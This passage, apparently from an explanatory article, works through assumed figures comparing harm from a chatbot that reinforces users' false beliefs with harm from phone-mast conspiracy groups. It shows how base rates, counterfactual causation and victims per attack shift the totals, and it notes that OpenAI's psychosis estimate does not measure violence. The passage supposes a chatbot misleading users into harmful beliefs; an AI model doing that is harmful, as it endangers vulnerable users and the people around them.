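| People taking part (assumed) | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Yearly chance that one of them seriously harms someone else because of a false belief (assumed) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
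| Cases per year | 1,000 | 100 |

A member of one of these groups is 100 times as likely as a chatbot user to hurt somebody, but the chatbot's users account for ten times as many cases because there are 1,000 times as many of them. If each user's risk were 10,000 times lower than a group member's, instead of 100 times lower, the groups would account for more cases.

The table doesn't show how many cases the chatbot or the groups caused. If 95 percent of the chatbot users' cases would have happened anyway, compared with half of the groups' cases, each setting would have caused 50. If a group attack also hurt three people on average, while a lone attacker hurt one, the cases caused by the groups would have injured 150 people and those caused by the chatbot 50.

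So the answer can change completely depending on numbers that nobody has measured. OpenAI's 0.07 percent estimate can't supply them because it covers possible signs of psychosis or mania, not violence.

The choice of comparison also matters. A chatbot has far more users than any collection of groups about phone masts, but social media platforms also have billions of users. In a comparison with social media as a whole, the chatbot's total harm would depend much less on how many users it has and much more on how often it misleads them and what they do next.
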